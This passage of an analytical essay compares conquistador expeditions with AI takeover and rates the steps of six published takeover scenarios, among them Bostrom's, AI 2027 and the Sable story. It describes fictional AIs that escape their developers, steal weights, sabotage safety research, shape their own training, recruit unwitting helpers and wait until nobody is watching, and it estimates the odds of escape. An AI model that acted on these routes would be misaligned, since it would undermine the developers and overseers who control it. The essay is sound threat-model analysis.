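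Hernando de Soto's expedition to Florida in 1539 is a better test, because he had most of what Narváez lacked. He had fought with Pizarro in Peru and brought about 600 men. Within weeks of landing, he found a Spaniard who had come to Florida in search of Narváez and lived there for about 11 years, much as Aguilar had lived among the Maya. De Soto tried the usual method of taking local rulers hostage, but each chief controlled only a small area, so he could not take over an empire by capturing one man. He died in 1542, and about half his men got out alive. The critic who disputed Kokotajlo's account similarly argues that the Maya held out longer than the Aztecs because they were already divided into many small states.

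The roughly 115 English colonists who settled at Roanoke, in what is now North Carolina, in 1587 also had an interpreter. Manteo, a local man, had learned English and visited England twice. The colonists arrived too late in the year to plant crops, during a severe drought, and after an earlier group of settlers had killed a local leader. Even with Manteo's help, they attacked a village to avenge a murder, then discovered that the people there were Croatoans, Manteo's own people, who were friendly to the colonists. The colony's governor went back to England for supplies, but war with Spain delayed his return until 1590, and by then everyone had gone.

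The Scottish colony at Darien, in Panama, had much more money. Investors in the Company of Scotland promised it £400,000, a large share of the country's wealth. Before the first fleet left in 1698, the directors interviewed Lionel Wafer, a surgeon who had lived among the local Guna people. The Guna welcomed the Scots as allies against Spain. But the settlers had brought heavy woollen cloth that hardly anybody wanted, disease killed many of them, and England forbade its colonies to trade with them. They left after about seven months. A second fleet sailed before reliable news of this reached Scotland, and its settlers surrendered to the Spanish in 1700. About 2,000 of the roughly 2,500 people who took part died.

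| Expedition | People | Local interpreter or informant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519 | 500 | Two within about two months | Took the Aztec capital in 1521 |
| Pizarro, 1531 | 180 | Trained before departure | Captured the Inca emperor in 1532 |
| Narváez, 1528 | 300 inland | None who could translate | Four survivors |
| De Soto, 1539 | 600 | Found within weeks | About half survived |
| Roanoke, 1587 | 115 | Manteo, from the start | Colony disappeared |
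| Darien, 1698–1700 | 2,500 | Wafer, then the Guna | About 2,000 deaths |

Both conquerors in the table had interpreters, and the only expedition without one did worst of those with known survivors. But three of the four failed expeditions also had good informants. Having an interpreter was far from a guarantee of success, and there are too few cases to say how much it improved an expedition's chances.

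### Was ignorance harmless?

Ignorance did harm the conquistadors. It contributed to the deaths of nearly all of Narváez's men, and because of it Cortés lost the Aztec capital for a year. Kokotajlo himself thinks that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spaniards in Spain and the Caribbean for 20 years, they would probably have crushed Cortés and many larger invasions after him. If knowledge could have helped the Aztecs that much, it is hard to believe that it made little difference to the Spaniards.

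These cases still support the weaker claim that an outsider can sometimes recruit people who already have the knowledge he lacks. Cortés did this fastest, finding interpreters in about two months and forming an alliance with Tlaxcala about five months later. He never had to understand Mexican politics as well as the Tlaxcalans did.

Three things seem to have made this possible. The informants had something to gain, such as revenge on the Aztecs, a throne in Bengal or, for Malintzin, a safer life than slavery. They also knew what the invaders most needed to find out. Wafer, by contrast, could describe Panama to the Scots but couldn't tell them how the English government would respond to their colony. Finally, the invaders could survive bad advice. Cortés withstood two weeks of attacks from people his allies had expected to welcome him, but Narváez had already lost his ships when he found out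 there was no gold in Apalachee.

Informants can also help the other side. According to Spanish accounts, Gonzalo Guerrero, another survivor of Aguilar's shipwreck, refused to rejoin his countrymen and taught the Maya how to fight them.

### How far this applies to an AI

Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI to be good at learning, so it could be dangerous even if it started out knowing only a few general facts about its creators. It would only need to be about as cunning relative to people as Cortés was relative to the Aztecs. He also suggests thinking of a takeover as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers somehow end up in charge.

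An AI would have big advantages over the conquistadors in recruiting informants. It already speaks most languages, can talk to thousands of people at once, and can compare their answers to find out who is lying. A model can also read about the experience of earlier conquerors, which Pizarro had to learn about by meeting Cortés. Modern employers explain their business to new staff, as North Korea's remote workers found.

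An AI may not find many people with the Tlaxcalans' reasons to help. They had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and could see that Cortés's army might win. Early in its plan, an AI has little to offer except money or useful work. That would be enough to recruit a translator, an accountant or someone to receive parcels, but it might not be enough for anyone who knew the AI's real aims. Hiding those aims would make each helper less likely to refuse, but any of them could still become a witness later.

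*Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* takes the comparison seriously but is more hopeful about people's chances than Kokotajlo's original post. It points out that the Aztecs could have defeated Cortés if events had gone slightly differently. He attacked when he did partly because he didn't want another European to get there first. Several AIs with different goals might also rush to act before their rivals, which might let people beat the first one that tried. According to the essay, early AIs would probably also need human collaborators, because an AI that waited until it could win alone might lose to a rival.

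This is plausible, but it depends on AIs having rival goals and being able to act on them, and the history can't establish either. It is better evidence that haste is risky. An AI that attacked before it had learned much would rely on allies to rescue it from its mistakes, as Tlaxcala rescued Cortés.

The Incas had never heard of the Spaniards' methods, whereas banks have long dealt with fraud, and companies and governments have spent much of 2026 investigating AI agents that broke into other people's systems. Power is also less concentrated now. An AI that captured one bank account or company would not gain control of the others, so the modern economy is more like the small chiefdoms that frustrated de Soto than like the Inca empire. This spread of power matters a good deal for a takeover, but much less for an AI that only wants its first $10,000.

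The biggest difference between the conquistadors and an AI is in who could stop them. To stop Cortés, the governor of Cuba had to assemble a fleet and send it across the sea, which took about a year. Cortés then defeated the men who came to arrest him and persuaded most of them to join him. If an AI is running on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off without sending anyone.

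## Published takeover scenarios, step by step

In most published takeover scenarios, the AI has to get around its developer's power to switch it off. In some, it copies itself to computers the developer doesn't control, and then needs money and helpers to stay there. In others, it stays where it is while its owners give it more and more power. The early steps examined so far matter much more in the first kind of scenario than in the second.

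### Six scenarios

The most abstract of the six scenarios is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, then prepares in secret. If its developers have isolated it, it talks one of them into letting it out or hacks its way out. It makes money, legally or otherwise, and buys computing power and data. Finally, it strikes with a weapon it has designed, such as nanotechnology that copies itself.

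In the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), people stay in charge of the AI, Prometheus. A secret team inside a company uses it to make money, starting with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks (extract in Nautilus). Prometheus then makes animated films and passes its inventions to human researchers (Impett, *Prometheus Wired*). The team eventually reshapes world politics through the news media (SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*).

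Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) describes AIs that are no cleverer than skilled people but very numerous. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The AIs make money, recruit people to rent servers and property for them, and build up an "AI headquarters" that is safe from shutdown.

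Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) takes place mostly inside a fictional AI company, OpenEye. Its model, U3, does more and more of the company's research, and the staff lose the ability to understand or control it. U3 later provokes a war between the United States and China and releases biological weapons.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, also follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival and the AI kills everyone. A model called Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes the US government's most trusted adviser and takes charge of building factories, robots and weapons. It then makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart,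 and the successor they design together releases biological weapons in 2030.

The last scenario is the Sable story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which SuperSummary summarises chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic has its new model, Sable, work on maths problems overnight. Sable answers them in a way that shapes its own further training, and Galvanic then releases it to corporate customers. Sable steals a copy of its own weights and gets 2,000 AI chips to run them on. It also secretly replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller public model, with weights it designed itself. Copies of Sable-mini work as freelancers, run scams and befriend lonely people. Sable sabotages rival AI companies and arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer, so that the survivors depend on Sable-mini for treatment and on robots for labour.

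None of these stories is evidence that events would happen this way, as most of the writers admit. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, considers it fairly hopeless to predict the details of a takeover, partly because an AI would favour plans nobody had foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to playing the chess program Stockfish, where people can predict that they will lose but not which moves will beat them. But Stockfish can see the whole board, and the comparison assumes that an AI could see the world as completely, which Lee disputes.

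Even so, the stories are useful for testing the counterargument, because each one has to specify what the AI would do first and what it would need to know.

### How to rate a step

The table rates the situated knowledge that each step needs:

- **Low:** the AI would usually succeed, over repeated attempts, with general knowledge alone.
- **Medium:** the AI needs to know about particular people or firms, but can normally find out along the way.
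- **High:** the AI would usually fail unless it already had such knowledge, or know-how that exists only in particular laboratories and workplaces.

It also rates the cost of a failed attempt:

- **Low:** the AI loses a little time or money, and the next attempt is about as likely to succeed.
- **Medium:** the AI loses an account, a helper or a large sum, but can carry on elsewhere.
- **High:** failure could expose the AI's aims or get it shut down.

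The same kind of step gets the same ratings in every story. The knowledge rating depends on what the step requires, even if the AI's owner has already supplied it. A question mark marks a doubtful rating. The table leaves out research on AI itself, which mostly requires general knowledge and computing power. For Karnofsky, the table follows his version with few AIs, in which the AI has to acquire the most for itself.

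| Scenario | Step | Situated knowledge | Cost of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Escapes its developers' computers | High | High | Depends on particular staff and security systems, and the developers are watching |
| Bostrom | Buys computing power | Medium | Medium | Banks and sellers ask more questions about large sums |
| Bostrom | Uses a decisive weapon | High? | High | Needs laboratory know-how, and a failed attack warns everyone |
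| Tegmark | Does small online tasks | Low | Low | The customer explains each task |
| Tegmark | Sells films and inventions | Medium? | Low | Sales show what people want, but distribution takes contacts |
| Tegmark | Gains political influence | High | High | Depends on particular politicians and quarrels, and exposure could bring in the authorities |
| Karnofsky | Escapes its developers' computers | High | High | As for Bostrom |
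| Karnofsky | Makes money by trading | High? | Low | Public information earns little, but losing trades raise no alarm |
| Karnofsky | Has people rent servers and property | Medium | Medium | Has to judge which strangers to rely on, and each could become a witness |
| Karnofsky | Uses a decisive weapon | High? | High | As for Bostrom |
| Clymer | Undermines its developer's oversight | High | High | Depends on how one company tests and monitors its models |
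| Clymer | Provokes a war | High | High | Depends on what particular leaders fear and believe |
| Clymer | Uses a decisive weapon | High? | High | As for Bostrom |
| AI 2027 | Undermines its developer's oversight | High | High | As for Clymer |
| AI 2027 | Gains political influence | High | High | As for Tegmark |
| AI 2027 | Builds factories and robots | High | Medium | Needs practical know-how, but a bad factory can be rebuilt |
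| AI 2027 | Uses a decisive weapon | High? | High | As for Bostrom |
| Sable | Undermines its developer's oversight | High | High | As for Clymer |
| Sable | Escapes its developer's computers | High | High | As for Bostrom |
| Sable | Gets 2,000 chips | Medium | Medium | As for Bostrom's purchases |
| Sable | Does freelance work and runs scams | Low | Low | The same approach works on many strangers |
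| Sable | Sabotages rival AI companies | High | High | Depends on each rival's systems and staff |
| Sable | Uses a decisive weapon | High? | High | As for Bostrom |

The doubts about trading and weapons matter most. The trading models described earlier didn't beat the market, but a much more capable AI might. Some of the missing knowledge about weapons may be unknown to everyone, in which case the AI would have to discover it rather than get it from a contact or employee.

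### The first step is usually a hard one

Only two of the 23 steps need little situated knowledge, and 17 need a lot. The order of the steps is more informative than the exact proportion, which means little because it depends on how finely the steps are divided. Splitting "runs scams" into ten separate frauds, for example, would have added more steps that need little situated knowledge.

Five of the six stories begin with a step that requires a lot of knowledge and leaves little room for error. The AI has to escape its developer, or keep the developer from noticing what it is doing, before it can earn its own money. The counterargument is right that the steps requiring little knowledge come before the weapons, but in the Sable story they come after the theft of the weights. Only Tegmark's story begins with the AI earning money easily, and there its owners want it to earn money and can handle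 anything that requires a legal identity.

Repeated attempts help much less with an escape than with a scam. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of escaping on each attempt, and its developer catches half of the failures, any one of which ends the plan once caught. By the formula used earlier, the AI's overall chance of escaping is only 18%. If better knowledge of the developer's security raises its chance per attempt to 60%, its overall chance rises to 75%. At this step, the sceptics are right that an ignorant AI would probably fail and someone would probably notice.

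A subplot of *AI 2027* shows how much an outsider would need to know. China wants to steal the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, but its leaders worry that they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would detect the theft and improve its security. They succeed with the help of an insider, after their spies have spent years infiltrating the company. Russia also tries, but fails because it started too late and didn't infiltrate the right places.

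An AI is in a better position than a foreign spy because it already runs on the computers it would have to leave. It may have written some of the company's code, and Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. So the first step can be feasible even if it requires a lot of situated knowledge, as long as the developer has given the AI that knowledge in the course of ordinary work.

Sable's first move depends on knowing that its developer, Galvanic, will train it further the next day on its answers. It repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems so that the training will strengthen them. It also avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because that would attract attention. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story has Sable adjust its own weights directly, partly because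 this is more like existing AI. That version would require less foresight about Galvanic's plans, but Sable would still have to change its weights without the company noticing.

### Where easy money runs out

The light steps also yield too little for some of their purposes in the stories. At the rental price of $4 an hour assumed earlier, Sable's 2,000 chips would cost $192,000 a day, or about $70 million a year. The most profitable cryptojacking campaign made about $20 million in three years, enough to rent the chips for 104 days. Sable gets its chips through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting computing power from existing server farms. Criminals have stolen sums this large, but usually with strategies that required some knowledge of the victim.

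The 2,000 chips would also be of limited use, since they could hold only 35 copies of Sable. Its weights take up eight terabytes, so a single copy would fill about 57 of the H200 chips described earlier. Sable reaches the rest of the world through its corporate customers and Sable-mini's users, who presumably pay for the computers. Even in the story with the most theft, people who choose to use the AI seem to provide most of its computing power.

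Tegmark's story also limits easy money. At first, Prometheus roughly doubles its owners' money every eight hours on Mechanical Turk, but it soon runs short of tasks, and the team can't make more than about $1 million a day there without attracting attention. That is still extremely high by the standards of the freelance market described earlier.

Karnofsky's AIs would face this problem on a larger scale. Cold Takes suggests that each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and that together they could form a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. But 300 million new traders couldn't all beat the market, and as many new programmers would drive down the price of programming. The AIs might create enormous wealth, but much of it would go to their customers. An economy also needs energy, factories and materials, which the AIs would have to buy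 from people or take over.

### Where the AI gets its knowledge

The fourth premise of the counterargument is that what an AI gains in the early steps lets it buy or discover the situated knowledge it needs for later ones. The scenarios contain examples of this, but more often the AI's owners and users supply the knowledge.

Agent-5 gets OpenBrain's internal messages and emails, which help make it better at office politics than any group of people. It learns what evidence would lead its oversight committee to stop the project and makes sure none appears. Senior officials then talk to it for hours every day, and copies on secure computers work with classified information. Within a few months it knows nearly everything important happening in the company and the US government.

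This is more believable than it may sound, because the people Agent-5 advises have good reasons to inform it. If it doesn't know which senator is blocking a bill, it can ask them. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that *AI 2027* would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That would lower the skill Agent-5 needs but not the knowledge, because lobbyists rely on contacts and private information.

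Sable gathers knowledge on a larger scale. Once the public is using Sable-mini, Sable can build a file on each user and decide how to manipulate them. Users tell Sable-mini about themselves, as victims of romance scams tell the scammer, but Sable doesn't have to find them because they come to Sable-mini for help.

Human recruits supply knowledge and labour in several scenarios. Karnofsky's AIs might win helpers by deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well after a takeover. Sable bribes biologists and finds a person to look after robots in a remote barn. MIRI points out that recruiting can be as simple as paying someone online for a task, without telling them what it is for or that an AI is paying. This works for tasks such as collecting a parcel, but less well if the AI needs a helper's judgement, because someone who doesn't know the plan can't warn that part of it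 will fail.

In these stories, money alone rarely gets the AI the knowledge it needs. The AI mostly spends it on chips, property and bribes. Bostrom's AI buys data, and Karnofsky's could presumably hire experts, but none of the six writers describes an AI that starts out ignorant and becomes competent by spending money, as premise 4 requires. They may have left this out because hiring lawyers and consultants makes a dull story, so the omission isn't evidence that it couldn't happen.

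The AIs' remaining source of knowledge is their own research. Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine and uses it to design the virus. Agent-4 studies how its own mind works to build Agent-5. Such research produces new general knowledge, but someone still has to make the virus in a real laboratory. In the Sable story, a researcher who thinks he is creating a cure makes it, so the AI gets the practical laboratory knowledge from him.

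### When owners hand over power

Agent-4 never tries to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues see no reason why it would, since OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility and will let it design the next model. The company and the government provide that successor with money, chips and an identity, so it doesn't have to find them itself. Clymer's U3 similarly gains most of its early power from inside its developer, and Prometheus's owners use it to make money for themselves.

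Karnofsky expects that, by default, companies will create huge numbers of AIs and use them throughout the economy, because that is profitable. Those AIs wouldn't need to get rich first, though some property of their own would still help them if people shut down the main data centres. If people instead created very few AIs, an AI that escaped could use the first money it made to rent more servers, run more copies of itself and make more money. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares such a world to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

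The money-making steps matter most in a world that uses AI cautiously. An AI that escaped there would find little competition for online work and plenty of computing power to rent. In late 2026 anyone can rent a leading model, so an escaped AI would compete with thousands of businesses using similar models. But it would have less need to escape, because many firms already connect AI agents to their accounts, files and customers.

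If owners hand over the resources, Lee's argument is much weaker, because they also give the AI the private knowledge he expects it to lack, making it at least as well informed as a knowledgeable employee.

The counterargument that phishing leaves room for mistakes also loses much of its relevance if the AI never needs to phish. The steps that replace phishing leave much less room for mistakes, because one owner can see the AI's work and switch off every copy. An AI in this position knows far more than a fraudster but has far fewer chances to try again.

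The sceptics' other claim, that people would notice a clumsy attempt and respond, therefore matters more. In *AI 2027*, people do find out, although another AI notices first. Agent-3, an older model that OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves Agent-4's results on some safety research, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. OpenBrain's researchers write a memo about these findings, somebody leaks it to the press, and the public is furious.

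The committee overseeing OpenBrain then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is inconclusive and the Chinese company is only two months behind. If two members had switched their votes, the story would have moved towards its slowdown ending, in which people keep control. Agent-4 therefore survives a failure that could have ended its plan, less because of its own skill than because its owners fear losing a race.

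OpenAI carried on after the alert in June 2026 but stopped a whole family of models after the Hugging Face attack in July. Stopping was probably easier in July because the evidence was clear and an outside company had been harmed. Agent-4's owners see only ambiguous signs, and they believe they would lose their lead by stopping.

In December 2027, Agent-5 might be able to seize power by force, but people could still switch it off, so it waits. It mostly obeys the rules and breaks them only when it is very sure that nobody will find out. Waiting works only if Agent-5 can judge its chances accurately, and Carlsmith lists accurate judgment among the conditions for a rational takeover attempt.

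Yudkowsky and Soares could have left out the acquisition stage as well. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. They think Galvanic could plausibly have asked Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable might then have become superintelligent without first stealing money or chips. Showing that Sable's frauds wouldn't work would therefore count against the part of the story that ordinary evidence can test, but it would not change their minds about the ending.

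### Fodor on weapons, research and money

Fodor, whose doubts about an AI's social skills came up earlier, has written more about the final steps than any other sceptic. He argued that three accounts of takeover, including Karnofsky's, give too little attention to how hard it is to make new technology.

Fodor doubts that adding more researchers, human or artificial, would greatly speed up science. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, without any obvious increase in the rate of progress. He thinks scientists in many fields are short of good data rather than intelligence. He also rejects the comparison with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in about a day. AlphaZero could practise by playing against itself, whereas a scientist has to find out how the world behaves.

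Fodor also thinks an AI would need years to develop and build weapons and would find it hard to keep the work secret, though he doesn't claim that these obstacles are impossible to overcome. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Such projects need special materials, precise equipment, long testing and know-how that people gain only by doing the work. An AI that designed a deadly germ would need to test it to be sure that it would work the first time.

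Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the number and intelligence of researchers must still be major factors. He cited AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the experience curve, the tendency of products to get cheaper and better as an industry puts more effort into them. Both examples help his case less than they seem to, because AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and experience curves usually describe what firms learn by making more of a product, which is the kind of learning Fodor has in mind.

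Kokotajlo also compared a superintelligence to people who complete video games at record speed. Even without exploiting bugs, they finish much faster than good players because they know exactly what to do. But they learned this by playing the same game hundreds of times. The comparison suggests that an AI could repeat a familiar project very quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the AI's first attempt at a new one.

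His best reply is that intelligence can replace some experiments. A scientist with better hypotheses and better-designed tests needs fewer experiments. An AI also wouldn't need to master every advanced technology, since a single technology that required little experimentation might be enough. If ten technologies each had an independent 5% chance of being that easy, the chance that at least one was would be about 40%. The chance would be much lower if they all depended on the same missing data or equipment, as Fodor would expect.

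Kokotajlo and Fodor disagree less about timing than their examples suggest. Kokotajlo expected it to take between a day and five years to get from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots, and guessed that Fodor might say three to ten years, so the ranges overlap. A three-year delay would be short for a military project, but it would give people a long time to notice the AI, especially if it were working in secret with stolen money.

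Fodor thinks the money would be vulnerable too, because governments can freeze assets and block transfers. If the AI controlled territory instead, governments could blockade it and impose sanctions. Fodor adds that Vladimir Putin has far more power than an AI could easily acquire and still struggles to impose his will on neighbouring countries.

Asset freezes would seriously threaten an AI with a large, known fortune. They would threaten an AI with many small accounts less, since authorities recover little criminal money, but such accounts wouldn't hold enough to build factories. Karnofsky proposes that human allies own the property, so that an AI headquarters looks like an ordinary business. Each owner would then have to explain where the money came from and could change sides.

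*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote after this exchange, avoids the problem. The government wants the factories and investors pay for them, so Agent-5 doesn't have to hide the work. It gives human workers detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and can presumably learn from the workers when its designs fail. About two and a half years pass between the first superintelligence and the biological attack. That is within Kokotajlo's range, but it gives the AI much more time to build and test than a secret project could count on.

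The factories still grow extremely fast, producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. To support this, Kokotajlo and colleagues observe that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose, because a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools, computer chips or steel. If the robot economy took ten years to double instead of one, Agent-5 would depend on human workers for much longer and would have to keep their trust throughout.
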